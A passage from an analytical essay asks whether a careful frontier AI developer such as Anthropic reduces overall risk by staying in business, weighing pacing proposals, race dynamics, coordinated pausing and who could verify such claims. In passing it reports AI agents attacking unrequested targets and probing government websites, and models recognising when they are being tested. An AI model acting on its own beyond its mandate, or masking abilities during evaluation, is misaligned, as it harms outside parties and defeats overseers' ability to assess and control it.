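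In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI systems were starting to speed up the development of their successors, and he cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first proposal. He wrote that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that he thinks a company that slowed down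 alone would lose that advantage.

Two months later, Amodei came close to asserting the total-risk condition itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that a company behaving as Anthropic intended to could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". For example, when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

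Rivals have followed Anthropic on some safety measures. When it announced its February policy, Anthropic (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies had added filters to block help with biological weapons. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman said after Amodei's September essay that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

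But a leading company can also push its rivals to go faster, and Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds that a company can encourage better practices without leading, though less powerfully. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its own standards are too low to make that worthwhile. The Business Times notes that ten days after calling for a slowdown, Anthropic released what it called its most powerful model yet. No developer seems to have published an estimate of how much danger its example removes compared with how much its competition adds, so nobody can say which column of the table describes Anthropic.

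### Whether a closure would move anyone

Critics who want a frontier developer to close believe its closure would alarm governments and rivals. If they are right, the closure would reduce the risk from rivals, and the firm's argument would fail.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, expects that pausing alone would backfire in today's politics. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that a company that did so would seem to be crying wolf, because it may go a long time without being able to show either that the risk is low or that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky also thinks that a lone pause would help rivals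 raise money and recruit staff. He compares the developers to competitors in a race, where the leader can most credibly offer a draw. He accepts, however, that pausing alone could become the right choice in some future circumstances.

The response to Amodei's essay gives Karnofsky some support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of rival companies welcomed the call for a slowdown, but President Trump rejected it and Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War tactic. But Anthropic was still building models when it made the call. A company that let itself go bankrupt rather than release a dangerous system would be giving up far more, and governments might find that harder to ignore. The sceptics could also be right that it would look like an ordinary business failure. No frontier developer has tried it, so both predictions are guesses.

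A closure might also make the race less urgent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If one of two leaders drops out, the other has less reason to hurry, but also one fewer competitor to embarrass it into being careful.

Some people would reply that China would catch up. Axios quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This argument supports keeping an American AI industry, but it supports keeping a particular firm in business only if the rest of the industry couldn't keep America ahead without it. Moreover, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would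 have less capable American models to draw on.

### Where the staff and the models would go

If a careful developer failed, many of its engineers would probably join rivals and help them build faster. Its safety researchers would probably join rivals too, and might persuade them to take more care. So the firm can't assume that its failure would end all its good influence.

But good researchers may achieve less at a company that doesn't listen to them. Frimpong (2026) studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* and concluded that competition can deprive ethics teams of influence over decisions even when the teams remain in place. He worked from company documents, public statements and reports, so his study can't show how often this happens or whether a careful company's former staff would fare better.

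The models themselves are more worrying, because the highest bidder for a powerful model in a liquidation might be a careless company. This is one of the better arguments for keeping a careful firm alive. But a government could deal with this danger by restricting who may buy the model, and the firm wouldn't have to release anything.

### If every developer says the same

Any developer can claim to be more careful than the rest. That can't be true of all of them, but they could all satisfy the total-risk condition at once.

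Suppose three developers each add 10 in 100,000 to the chance of disaster, for a total of 30. If any one of them closes, the other two feel less pressure to behave well, and the risk from each rises to 16, for a total of 32. Each developer can truthfully say that its closure would make the world more dangerous. Yet if all three held back their dangerous systems, the total would be zero. The claim can therefore be true of every firm and still be a better argument for stopping together than for letting each of them go ahead.

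*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work, and the other developers would hear about it and pause too. A firm that could save itself by joining such a scheme would have an alternative to the risky release, so its plea of necessity would fail.

Karnofsky doubts that an agreement of this kind is realistic. Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem, but he writes that he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, because some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the firm has fewer alternatives and its rivals are more dangerous. But rivals that would exploit a pause are also unlikely to copy any safeguard that slows them down, so the firm's example would do less to reduce the risk they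 pose.

### What restraint has cost so far

A careful firm needs to make this argument only if caution threatens its survival, and in 2026 there was little sign of that. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. The Associated Press reports that later that month it paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and neither that pause nor the later delay to its next model seems to have deterred investors.

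The older safeguards did not ruin Anthropic either. The company says it introduced those it had promised for its current level of capability "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Amodei writes that it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, it remained one of the most valuable companies in the world despite those sacrifices.

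These were short pauses by companies with eager investors, so they show very little about what a year's delay would do to a company short of cash. Stricter safeguards could also cost much more. Karnofsky thinks that protecting Anthropic's models against hackers working for governments would have required a pause, possibly of years, or security strict enough to have a similar effect. But a developer that says caution will bankrupt it needs evidence about its own finances, not just evidence that it has faster rivals.

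Financial pressure can also make a careful company less careful. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft as it hurried to catch up with Airbus, and people died. Owners of a nearly insolvent firm have particular reason to gamble. If the example firm releases its system, its rivals may conclude that such risks are now normal. Its past good influence is then a poor guide to how its survival would affect safety.

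### Who could check the claim

To support its claim, a firm would need evidence that its rivals' safeguards are worse than its own, that its actions make those rivals safer, and that this benefit outweighs the danger from its own systems and from any extra speed it causes.

Evidence about influence is the hardest to get. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks soon after Anthropic's, but they might have done so anyway, and publishing a framework doesn't show how much danger a company removed. It would be stronger evidence if rivals had dropped an expensive safeguard soon after Anthropic did, or kept one only while competing with it for staff. An investigator could also check whether rivals shortened their safety tests whenever Anthropic released a new model. If they did, that would count against the claim.

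A firm can't collect most of this evidence by itself. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have, and often even how capable their unreleased models are. Evaluators embedded in several companies could compare them, if the companies let the evaluators see enough and share what they found. thezvi reports that the companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

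A firm is also a poor judge of its own importance. Karnofsky recalls that under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he was glad to remove the pressure. A board facing liquidation would feel much more pressure, and would be deciding both how dangerous its product is and how badly the world needs the company. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but thezvi objects that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would notice.

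Anthropic's policy has some protection against this. If the company goes ahead with a risky system largely because rivals pose similar risks, its report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and say what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors, must both approve the report. But relying on this argument isn't enough to require an outside review. The February version requires one only when the report covers models above a very high level of capability and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

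Independent reviewers are also hard to find. Anthropic says they must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees have friends in the small field of AI safety, and could become major donors to the charities best qualified to review the company. He doubts that government agencies would want to comment publicly on individual companies. A regulator with the power to inspect every developer would be in a better position, because it could compare their safeguards directly and wouldn't need any particular developer to survive.
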